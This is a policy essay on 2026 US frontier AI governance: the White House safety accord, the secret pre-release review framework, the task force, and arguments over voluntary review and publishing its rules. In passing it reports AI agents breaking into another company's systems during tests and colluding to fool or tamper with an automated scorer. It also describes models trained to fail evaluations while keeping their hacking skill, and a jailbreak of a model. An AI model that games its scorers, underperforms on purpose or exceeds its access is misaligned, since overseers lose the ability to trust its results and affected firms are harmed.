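Eight weeks after the August meeting, Trump hosted technology executives at a lunch in the East Room of the White House. He and six of them signed a short document, which he then posted on Truth Social. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but much of the press calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The second name is a little misleading. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but the accord covers frontier models, including those already in use. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

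The signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google;
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic;
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta;
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI;
- Elon Musk, for xAI;
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia.

The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists Pichai under Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Musk under SpaceXAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day, which may be why Brockman signed instead.

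Microsoft did not sign, although it had a testing agreement with CAISI and, by Forlini's account, sent people to the August meeting. A photograph published with the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* shows Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, at the lunch, but AMD did not sign either. Nvidia did, although it is much better known for chips than for models.

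The pact itself fills a single page, and the signatures take up another. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
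2. **An internal checking team.** The company gives a team the authority to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

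Banks and listed companies guard against fraud and accounting errors in much the same way. Suppose a model tries to log in to another firm's computer during a test. The company's monitoring should detect and stop the attempt. If the alarm fails, the internal team should find out why and have it repaired. The outside auditor should later check that such alarms work, and the board committee should hear about the failure from someone other than the manager responsible for it.

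How well this works will depend on details missing from the one-page document. The four layers do not define a frontier model, set a deadline for putting the controls in place, or require disclosure of the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

The third layer has a gap because the outsider judges whether the company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works even though the model is dangerous in a way none of them was built to detect. An evaluator who tested the model directly might find the danger, but the wording lets a company choose an auditor instead.

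The company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a November commentary, calls for rules for auditors. It argues that a credible market in audits would protect both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by competitors. The worry about undercutting is reasonable, since a thorough audit costs more than a superficial one, and a company that wants only a certificate has little reason to pay the difference.

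The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...", and that they would carry out the four layers whether or not the law required them.

### A "morally binding" promise

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. A company that never appointed an outside auditor would break its commitment but face no penalty under the accord itself.

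Other laws might still give the promises some force. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office and now helps to lead its work on AI, and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law that rival traditional government oversight. They probably reason that a company that sells shares may not mislead investors about important facts, and that once an auditor has told the directors in writing that a safety control does not work, the directors can no longer plead ignorance if the company keeps assuring investors that it does.

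This pressure is real but limited. Securities law protects people who lose money on their investments, which usually excludes a bank or hospital that suffers a break-in. It also punishes false statements more readily than risky decisions, so a company could disclose a danger frankly and carry on. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its share sale warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The pressure is greatest on companies whose shares already trade publicly, such as Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI had just delayed its public offering.

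Consumer law is another possibility. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, and it has often treated a broken public promise as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named only the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball thought the FTC's omission notable, though Trump seems to have been talking about criminals rather than companies that break the accord.

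The people in the room described the accord differently. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg gave one of the clearest explanations of the text, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He also called it a start and said it was not "the only thing that we will ever do". David Sacks, who had helped to stop the May signing, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as a declaration that the job was done. The line about future laws is vague enough that all of them could accept it.

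### Testing by the government and policing by the company

The August framework and the September accord are both voluntary. The framework lets the government test a model before its release, while the accord leaves the checking to the company and the auditor it hires. Some press coverage treats them as stages of one policy despite this difference.

The framework and the accord also apply at different times. In the earlier example, a covered model goes to banks and utilities on 1 May 2027 and to the public on 1 June. If the framework follows the June order, the government could examine the model from 1 April. The order doesn't provide for examination during the months of training before that, or after the model is on sale. The accord's controls, which don't involve the government, would run from the start of training for as long as customers use the model.

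The accord also covers a wider range of dangers. The June order bases coverage on hacking ability alone, while the accord also includes biological and chemical threats. On hacking, the order is mainly about what a person could do with a model that is good at breaking into computers, while the accord also deals with models that break in without being asked. A company can have either problem without the other, because a model's hacking ability doesn't determine whether it stays within its limits.

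The accord's four layers also have no exception for open-weight models. Read literally, the accord means that a signatory planning to publish a model's weights should apply the same controls and audits to that model as to any other, even though the August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from government review.

Neither arrangement gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. Under the framework, as far as outsiders know, a developer could release a model on schedule even if testers told it that the model was alarmingly good at hacking. The accord has the board committee ensure that the company fixes its problems, but does not require the company to hold a model back until they are fixed.

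Trump's defence of self-policing is hard to reconcile with his June order. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said after the lunch, citing their complexity. CAISI's staff had been doing more or less that for two years, and the order rests on the assumption that they and the NSA can do it usefully. Still, the accord did not replace the reviews. A week later, Curi described the reviews as an existing process that Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged.

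### How much the accord owes to the July talks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in both the July talks and the accord, and Meta and Nvidia joined at the August meeting. By September the administration had spent months working with these companies on a voluntary basis, which must have made it easier to bring them together. The September lunch seems unlikely to have been the unexplained event mentioned in the August invitations, because two months is a long wait for a follow-up and the event was supposed to relate to the review framework, which the accord's published terms do not address.

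The accord's contents suggest that it responded to recent AI incidents more than to the July talks. None of the main subjects in July (the threshold, the benchmarks, the length of a review and the choice of early recipients) is among its terms. Its most specific promise, that models will not hack or access systems "in unintended ways", matches a run of incidents that companies had disclosed since July. Mascellino makes this connection and notes that three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made the disclosures. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Duball cites the incidents as part of the background, along with developers' calls to slow frontier development.

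The incidents explain the September accord much better than the July talks do. OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems in July, so the problem was public when the August framework came out. But the agencies were carrying out an order written in early June, before the disclosures began, and that order dealt with what models could help attackers do. Officials who wanted to respond to models that had misbehaved in the companies' own tests needed something other than the framework.

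One idea from July, Bessent's reported plan for an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA, may have lasted better than the framework. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The accord's regular meetings, at which the companies will write their own standards, could grow into such a body. However, no source shows that Bessent's draft led to either the proposed organisation or the meetings, and self-regulation is an obvious idea for an administration that opposes new laws.

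### October to December

On Sunday 4 October, five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Curi also describes Kupor as a co-chair. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, had just become the administration's "AI czar", its lead official on AI. In the spring, Cairncross had wanted to put model evaluation under the office of the director of national intelligence. With Clayton's new roles, the intelligence agencies gained some of the influence they had missed in the June order, though Commerce kept the reviews.

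Daws says the task force's purpose is to put the accord into operation, but its members will first have to agree among themselves. Some officials around it, such as Bessent and Wiles, have favoured a degree of oversight. Others, including Sacks and Emil Michael at the Pentagon, worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Axios that fixed legislation could have unintended consequences, and suggested that the group might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He planned to begin by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

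Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. It has 120 days to make its recommendations. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement, or on 12 February if counted from the report of the charter.

According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force made one immediate demand, that AI companies report incidents to it, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This goes beyond the accord, under which reports go only to the company's own board. If the companies comply, officials will learn about misbehaving models without waiting for a public announcement. It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that didn't report an incident, since the accord gives it no powers and no new law accompanied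 the warning.

There is less evidence about the last weeks of the year. The August framework is not known to have been published or amended, and no companies beyond the original six are known to have signed the accord. No signatory is publicly known to have named its outside auditor or published an audit under the accord. The Federal News Network commentary of 9 November, nearly six weeks after the signing, still called for rules on how those auditors should work.

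## The case for keeping review voluntary and light

At the end of 2026, both the government's reviews and the companies' self-policing still depended on the companies' consent. Defenders of this arrangement had different reasons. Trump's officials mainly wanted to avoid slowing the industry down, and David Sacks feared that any review would grow into a licensing requirement. The companies wanted a process they could plan around, and cared least about keeping it voluntary.

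### Innovation, China and partnership

In its June fact sheet, the White House contrasted Trump's approach with President Biden's "top-down" regulation and wrote that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them". The White House science office was blunter in a post on X, quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on the conservative site NewsBusters. It wrote that the government was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

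Burdensome rules are a reasonable worry because models change every few months, and a compulsory test takes much longer to write, challenge and amend. An outdated test could hold up harmless models and pass dangerous ones, while officials can revise a voluntary framework as soon as they see it failing. But a settled review process could also speed up adoption. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that big companies and infrastructure operators may put off using the newest models if they cannot tell whether those models expose them to serious risks.

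The second argument is that each week an American model waits for review gives Chinese developers time to catch up, because American review does not bind them. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when Trump cancelled the May signing, he said the United States was leading and he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way".

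The June export controls give this argument some support. Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and had it identify several software flaws, and the Commerce Department responded by barring foreigners from the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is correct, the restriction kept very little from a hostile state, while Anthropic's customers lost the model for 19 days.

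Still, a short review before release is unlikely to shrink the US technical lead much. During the review, the developer can keep training its next model, and foreign competitors cannot yet study or imitate the finished one. The developer does lose sales and early customers. Competition with China is a much stronger argument against rules that would slow training than against a few weeks' wait before launch.

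The administration's third argument is that government and industry can fix software flaws faster as partners. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Mythos had found 6,202 high- and critical-severity flaws in open-source software by early June. The June order's clearinghouse needs willing companies to help confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and decide which to patch first. A firm that fears a penalty may tell officials only what the law requires. Anthropic, by contrast, offered to have its engineers work alongside government testers, share reports on attackers before publishing them, and supply computing power for the tests.

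John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, questioned what the government would do with a model it received 30 days early. He told the same outlet that when a researcher reports a flaw to a software company, the company can act on the report. Officials who received a model would still have to find the flaws. Their best option is probably to use the model to search the government's own systems and widely used software, then pass what they find to the clearinghouse. That would take skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and 30 days is a short time to find flaws and get them patched.

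### What Sacks feared from the May draft

Sacks had attended official briefings on the May draft and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

It is less certain that technology executives pressed the same case. Musk and Meta dispute reports that the calls to Trump came before the cancellation. Musk wrote that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign, adding, "I still don't know what was in that executive order". Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation had also come afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the draft, so the industry did not have a single view of it.

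Sacks's fear is plausible even though the draft disclaimed any licensing scheme. If the largest developers take part because the burden on them is small, banks and insurers may start to ask whether a model has been reviewed, and a developer that skips review may look reckless. By then the government would have the staff, the tests and a habit of using them, so making review compulsory would be a small step. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the signed version's review windows and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

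Sacks also had reason to worry about what a later government might do. Kahn cites a poll of Republican voters in which 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security, and 79% wanted testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked Trump to require tests and approval.

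Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become the template for a mandatory one, and that officials who help choose early recipients could end up picking winners. But they think having no order would be worse, because government access would continue through back channels on terms that officials set case by case, which the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless". There was already evidence for this in May, when, Kahn notes, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies while applying less scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. In June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic without needing a review scheme, so stopping the May draft would not have taken away that power.

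A source told Axios that by the time Trump signed, Sacks had secured the shorter window, the voluntary terms and a promise that the order would cover only advanced models (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the ban on licensing. The leaked May draft already contained the ban, so if they were responsible for it, they had secured it before the cancelled ceremony.

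The promise about advanced models is weaker than it looks. Sacks wrote on X that those involved had agreed to cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and to leave out small updates such as the move from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. But the order has no such limit and leaves the threshold to officials, whose successors may not feel bound by Sacks's account of what was agreed.

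### What 14, 30 and 90 days would cost

Sacks called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Whether he is right depends on what else a developer has to do in those 30 days.

Suppose a developer finishes a major model every four months, or 120 days, and the government uses its whole review window each time. Without review, this developer would release three models a year. The third column of the table assumes that the developer needs 30 days for its own final checks and launch preparations, and can give officials a nearly finished model at the start of that period. The fourth column uses the harsher assumption that the whole window is added to the developer's schedule and that work on the next model stops until the current one is released.

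| Government's window | Share of a 120-day cycle | Added delay if 30 days of company checks overlap | Releases a year if the next model has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | None | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 25% | None | 2.4 |
| 90 days | 75% | 60 days | 1.7 |

Sacks's claim holds if the review overlaps with the developer's own testing, which is a reasonable assumption for a large developer that tests its models carefully anyway. If the model is already finished when officials receive it, a 30-day review delays release by a quarter of a cycle. His objection to a 90-day review is strong in either case, since the review would delay release by 60 days with the overlap, or cut releases from three a year to fewer than two without it.

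The last column is probably too pessimistic, because big developers usually work on the next model while they test the current one. The schedule then moves back only once, and the company still releases three models a year. But when a full 90-day wait ended, the company would be only a month from finishing its next model, and a company on a three-month cycle would always be selling a model one generation behind its best. Companies that wait would also fall behind any rival that skips the review. Frazier and Rozenshtein list this among the real costs of a 90-day window. It also counts against keeping the review voluntary, because a voluntary scheme delays only the companies that cooperate, while a compulsory one would delay all American developers.

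A longer window also means that testers have more models to review at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that developers released six models in one three-month period. If all six had needed review and each had taken 90 days, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time. At 30 days each it would have been reviewing two, and at 14 days about one. This is a good argument for a short window because CAISI is a small office, although the government could also hire more testers.

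Two launches in the summer of 2026 illustrate the delays. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June, and GPT-5.6 became widely available two weeks later, on 9 July. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. Both interruptions were shorter than the 30 days in the June order, but neither company could have planned for them.

### The companies' case for one agreed process

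The companies objected to this uncertainty more than to the testing. When OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, it wrote that such an arrangement should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. It asked for a repeatable process instead. On the day of the full release, Sam Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

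A predictable date helps a developer reserve computing capacity for a launch and tell business customers when to expect it. A fixed 30-day wait may well be less of a burden than an open-ended one that turns out to last 14 days. By September Altman was calling the review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This suggests that the reviews had become easier for OpenAI, though he did not say how long this one took.

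The companies also want to pass one set of tests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in July for a "consistent and repeatable approach" in which federal experts do the technical work, since they can use classified information, which state governments mostly cannot. In his essay *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), he supports the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed but warns against each state adding its own requirements.

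Anthropic drew a narrower lesson from losing Fable 5. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is (a jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), and so no agreed point at which officials should step in. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
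- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if, as Anthropic reported, weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale might have spared everyone the 19 days. But Anthropic designed this scale after the event, and officials would want to do the scoring themselves.

Anthropic's account of its dealings with the government shows why companies wanted a known point of contact. Over ten weeks, the company worked with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and several national security agencies. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which appeared the day after Trump signed the order, proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety, though the order had given the key decision to the NSA.

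The three companies disagree about what should come next. Kent Walker's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026) sets out Google's plan for an industry-backed body to check voluntary audits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* he proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator. Developers would at first voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States.

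Dario Amodei of Anthropic would skip the voluntary stage and wants an agency that could block a release from the first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares this agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In its June statement, Anthropic supports a shared voluntary standard, but only as a step towards rules "codified in strong regulation".

In the Financial Times on 1 July, the day the newspaper broke the news of the talks, Altman called for an international forum led by the United States. It would set standards, assess models impartially, and give the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules. The promise of access would make others comply. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that it is harder for inspectors to see what a company is training inside a data centre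 than to visit a nuclear plant. A country with good models of its own, such as China, would also have less reason to accept the bargain. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

By September, OpenAI no longer treated voluntary review as sufficient on its own. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), writing that AI's growing role in its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The administration can fairly cite the companies in support of a single, quick process, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Hassabis in support of keeping that process voluntary permanently.

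Critics suspect the big developers of wanting rules that only they have the resources to meet, since they already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts. Lehane and Hassabis both answer that the rules should exempt anyone well behind the frontier. That would protect small companies while they stay behind, but a start-up that caught up would face all the requirements at once. A light process is easier on newcomers than a licence would be, so this criticism partly supports the administration's position.

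### The Cato Institute's qualified welcome

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly welcomed the companies policing themselves. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the September accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but cautions that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

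A month earlier his colleague Kevin Frazier, who also co-wrote the essay on the cancelled signing, had given the idea of a FINRA for AI only a "yellow light". In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that new governance should address clear market failures or cases where regulatory uncertainty prevents important development.

The events of 2026 arguably meet both conditions. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted break-in may never have bought the model or had any say in how its developer released it, which economists would call a market failure. The uncertainty was plain in June, when two leading developers could not tell when they would be allowed to sell their newest models freely. Frazier's test therefore allows a short review of the few models that are very good at hacking, though a licence for every frontier model would be harder to justify.

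A harder problem for Cato's side is that the existing arrangement may not be self-regulation at all. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, from BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes for other industries, points out that the June order neither encourages independent self-regulation nor offers a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that follow agreed rules. The accord comes closer to self-regulation, but no independent body could discipline a signatory.

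FINRA can fine or expel its members, and most American firms that trade securities for the public have to belong to it. An AI equivalent with the same powers would be self-regulation, but it would no longer be voluntary. Antitrust law is a further problem, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can be sued. If AI companies wanted to delay dangerous models together, they might need Congress to protect them from such lawsuits.

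## The case for publishing the rules

Even organisations that favour light regulation complained that hardly anyone could read the August framework. The Cato Institute, which would later welcome the companies' September accord, argued on 10 August that evaluations should give people outside the company some reason to trust a model. If nobody knows who the evaluators are or what they look for, a favourable review reassures no one, and people may suspect that the company got it through political connections.

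Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling". In a post that Forlini quotes, he wrote that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that firms outside the 4 August briefing might stay out of the reviews, in which case secrecy would reduce the early access the government wanted.

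The firms at the briefing also had limited access to the final text. According to Axios, officials did not let them scan or photograph it, so they were essentially working from memory.

### The letter of 9 September

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* how far apart the signatories were politically. The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, signed alongside the consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

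These groups seldom want the same AI policy, and they had different suspicions about the unpublished text. R Street's Adam Thierer, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, worried that it demanded too much of companies and feared a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules and called the framework "the rulebook for ensuring they don't endanger the public", worried that nobody could hold companies to it. Neither could check without reading the text. Trump's predecessor faced the same kind of complaint when Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024) announced a similar suit for records about his AI order.

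The signatories' main argument is about accountability. They wrote that the government has an "unequivocal duty" to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the text, argues in more detail that Congress cannot oversee terms it has not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and a company left out cannot learn why. The framework affects not only the companies that took part but also the competitors of any firm that gets early access. This weakens the reply the administration could make, that a voluntary framework binds nobody and is therefore more like a contract than a law.

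The letter also warns that officials will hold "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". This overstates the June order, since nothing in Section 3 lets officials stop a launch. The warning is much more accurate about early access. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's list of records withheld from Protect Democracy includes 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, identifying the trusted partners that officials had cleared to receive a covered model before release. So officials were approving recipients by name for at least five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards.

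Another argument is that sharing the text only with the largest companies could entrench their models. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one for review, or what would happen if they did. Being excluded lets them release a model without waiting up to 30 days, but it may hurt them if a cautious hospital or bank treats a government review as a mark of quality. Publishing the text would not end their exclusion, but these developers would at least know whether they could volunteer.

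Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) quotes sworn statements from people who said the secrecy was affecting their businesses. Tom Chavez, who finances and builds start-ups, said that secret rules favour established companies because new ones have no government-relations staff. Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that check the safety of AI systems, said that investors can put a price on burdensome rules but not on unknowable ones. Both men have money at stake, and the passages quoted are mostly predictions. Arthur Rothrock's legal software company had actually been harmed, losing access to two Anthropic models without notice on 12 June. But the export controls caused this, seven weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so publishing the framework would not have helped him.

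Finally, the signatories want Congress to have the text while it writes its own rules for frontier AI. This does not strictly require publication, because congressional committees can read classified documents in private, but state legislators usually cannot. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said in his sworn statement that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". His colleagues were about to vote on SB 813, a bill covering cybersecurity and the autonomy of AI models. He added that federal officials reportedly held that federal policy might override state AI laws. A state's law could therefore conflict with a document that its legislators were not allowed to read.

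### The reasons for secrecy

In August the White House gave reporters no real reason for withholding the text. One official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

The lawsuit produced little at first. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a September release of 132 pages in which officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Protect Democracy. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter covers 30 records totalling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. One record, dated 31 July, is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three Freedom of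 Information Act exemptions, which protect national security, information that another law keeps confidential (here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information), and internal deliberations. The office warned in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

These grounds are hard to reconcile with what officials had already said and done. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The June order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The agencies may have classified it later, or it may contain a few classified passages. But the government also wrote that it could not release any part separately, which is difficult to believe if the framework repeats the 30-day limit that is already public in the order.

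The claim about deliberations looks even weaker. That exemption mainly protects advice officials give before a decision, and the White House had announced that this framework was complete and shown it to companies. But it can also cover communications with the president, so the government may have a better argument than the public index shows. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of this.

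The case for secrecy is stronger for some of the material. A test that measures how well a model writes exploits may contain working exploits or reveal unpatched software flaws. Publishing it would help people who could not have found them alone.

Publishing a test also makes it less accurate. A developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail the exercises officials use while keeping it good at hacking everything else. An honest developer could accidentally raise its model's score if the exercises and their solutions ended up in the web text it trains on.

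The models themselves may also look for ways to cheat. The independent evaluator METR examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during testing, and found that the agents had worked together on several projects to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. Details of how the government scores its tests would help such agents cheat, so the scoring software should probably stay as secret as the exercises.

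Most of the critics accept that some details should stay secret. The coalition's letter says there "may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", and the Cato Institute wanted officials to restrict only the details that could help an attacker. Protect Democracy told the court that it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. But according to the nonprofit's memorandum, Jake Taylor, CAISI's founding director, argued in August that the government should create public, standardised testing tools, and that trusted and independent standards were worth any risk from disclosure. His argument seems right for general tools that developers could use to check their own models, but less convincing for the exact exercises that decide whether a model is covered.

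### Which parts secrecy protects

The dispute is easier to judge one part of the framework at a time. The table lists the parts such a review scheme would probably have, though no public source confirms that the August framework includes all of them.

| Part | What publication could give away | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and scoring | Working attack methods, and exercises to train for | Keep secret |
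| Threshold | How to stay just below it, for anyone who also knows the tests | Describe the ability in words and keep the score secret |
| Procedure | How the government stores and guards unreleased models | Publish the rest |
| Time limits | Nothing; the order already gives the 30-day maximum | Publish |
| Appeals | Nothing | Publish, or state that there are none |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Publish |
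| Names of trusted partners | Targets for spies, and companies' customer lists | Keep secret at least until general release |

Secrecy is most useful for the test items, which are probably not in the framework. The June order puts benchmarking in a separate process, and the framework's seven pages could hardly hold a set of hacking exercises. Most of what the framework should contain, such as deadlines, confidentiality terms and the way to contact the government, would be of little use to an attacker.

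Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question, and the critics do not quite agree on it. Protect Democracy does not ask for it to be published, while the Cato Institute wants officials to publish their definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the secret American benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for classifying AI systems by risk.

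Officials might satisfy both sides by describing the rules in words. They could announce, for instance, that the standards cover any closed model able to take over a simulated company network without human help. They would not have to reveal the network's design or the number of successes required. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes at least this much about its own tests. A developer could then try its model on similar exercises and get a rough idea of whether the standards would cover it.

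The names of trusted partners are also sensitive. A list of organisations that hold an unreleased model would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to attack, and the government says the names come from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. But companies do not always keep such names secret, as Anthropic named its launch partners for Mythos Preview. Publishing the names once a model was on general sale would avoid most of the spying risk and let competitors check for favouritism. None of these concerns applies to the criteria for choosing partners.

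### A developer that was not briefed

Suppose a company with 80 employees sells a coding model over the internet and keeps its weights private. The company was not invited to the White House on 4 August. Its newest model does about as well on public hacking exercises as Mythos Preview did in April 2026, and the company plans to give it to several power utilities on 1 March 2027, before general sale. The company wants to know whether the new model is a covered frontier model.

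The company can learn from Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Its model is closed-source, but it may or may not count as state of the art, depending on whether officials compare it with the best models of early 2026 or early 2027. The framework reportedly does not specify which comparison applies or define "national security risk". One of Axios' sources later described the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may be enough for OpenAI, which has dealt with the same officials for months, but it does not help a newcomer.

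The June order allows the company to ask the government, but it wouldn't know whether to approach the NSA, the national cyber director's office or the Commerce Department. In September, Axios' sources said it was still unclear how to engage the government.

To give officials the full 30 days, the company would have to submit the model by 30 January. If it did not find the right office until 15 February, it could give officials 14 days or postpone the release to 17 March. Submitting an early version in December would not solve the problem, because officials have reportedly encouraged companies to send models as close to release as possible.

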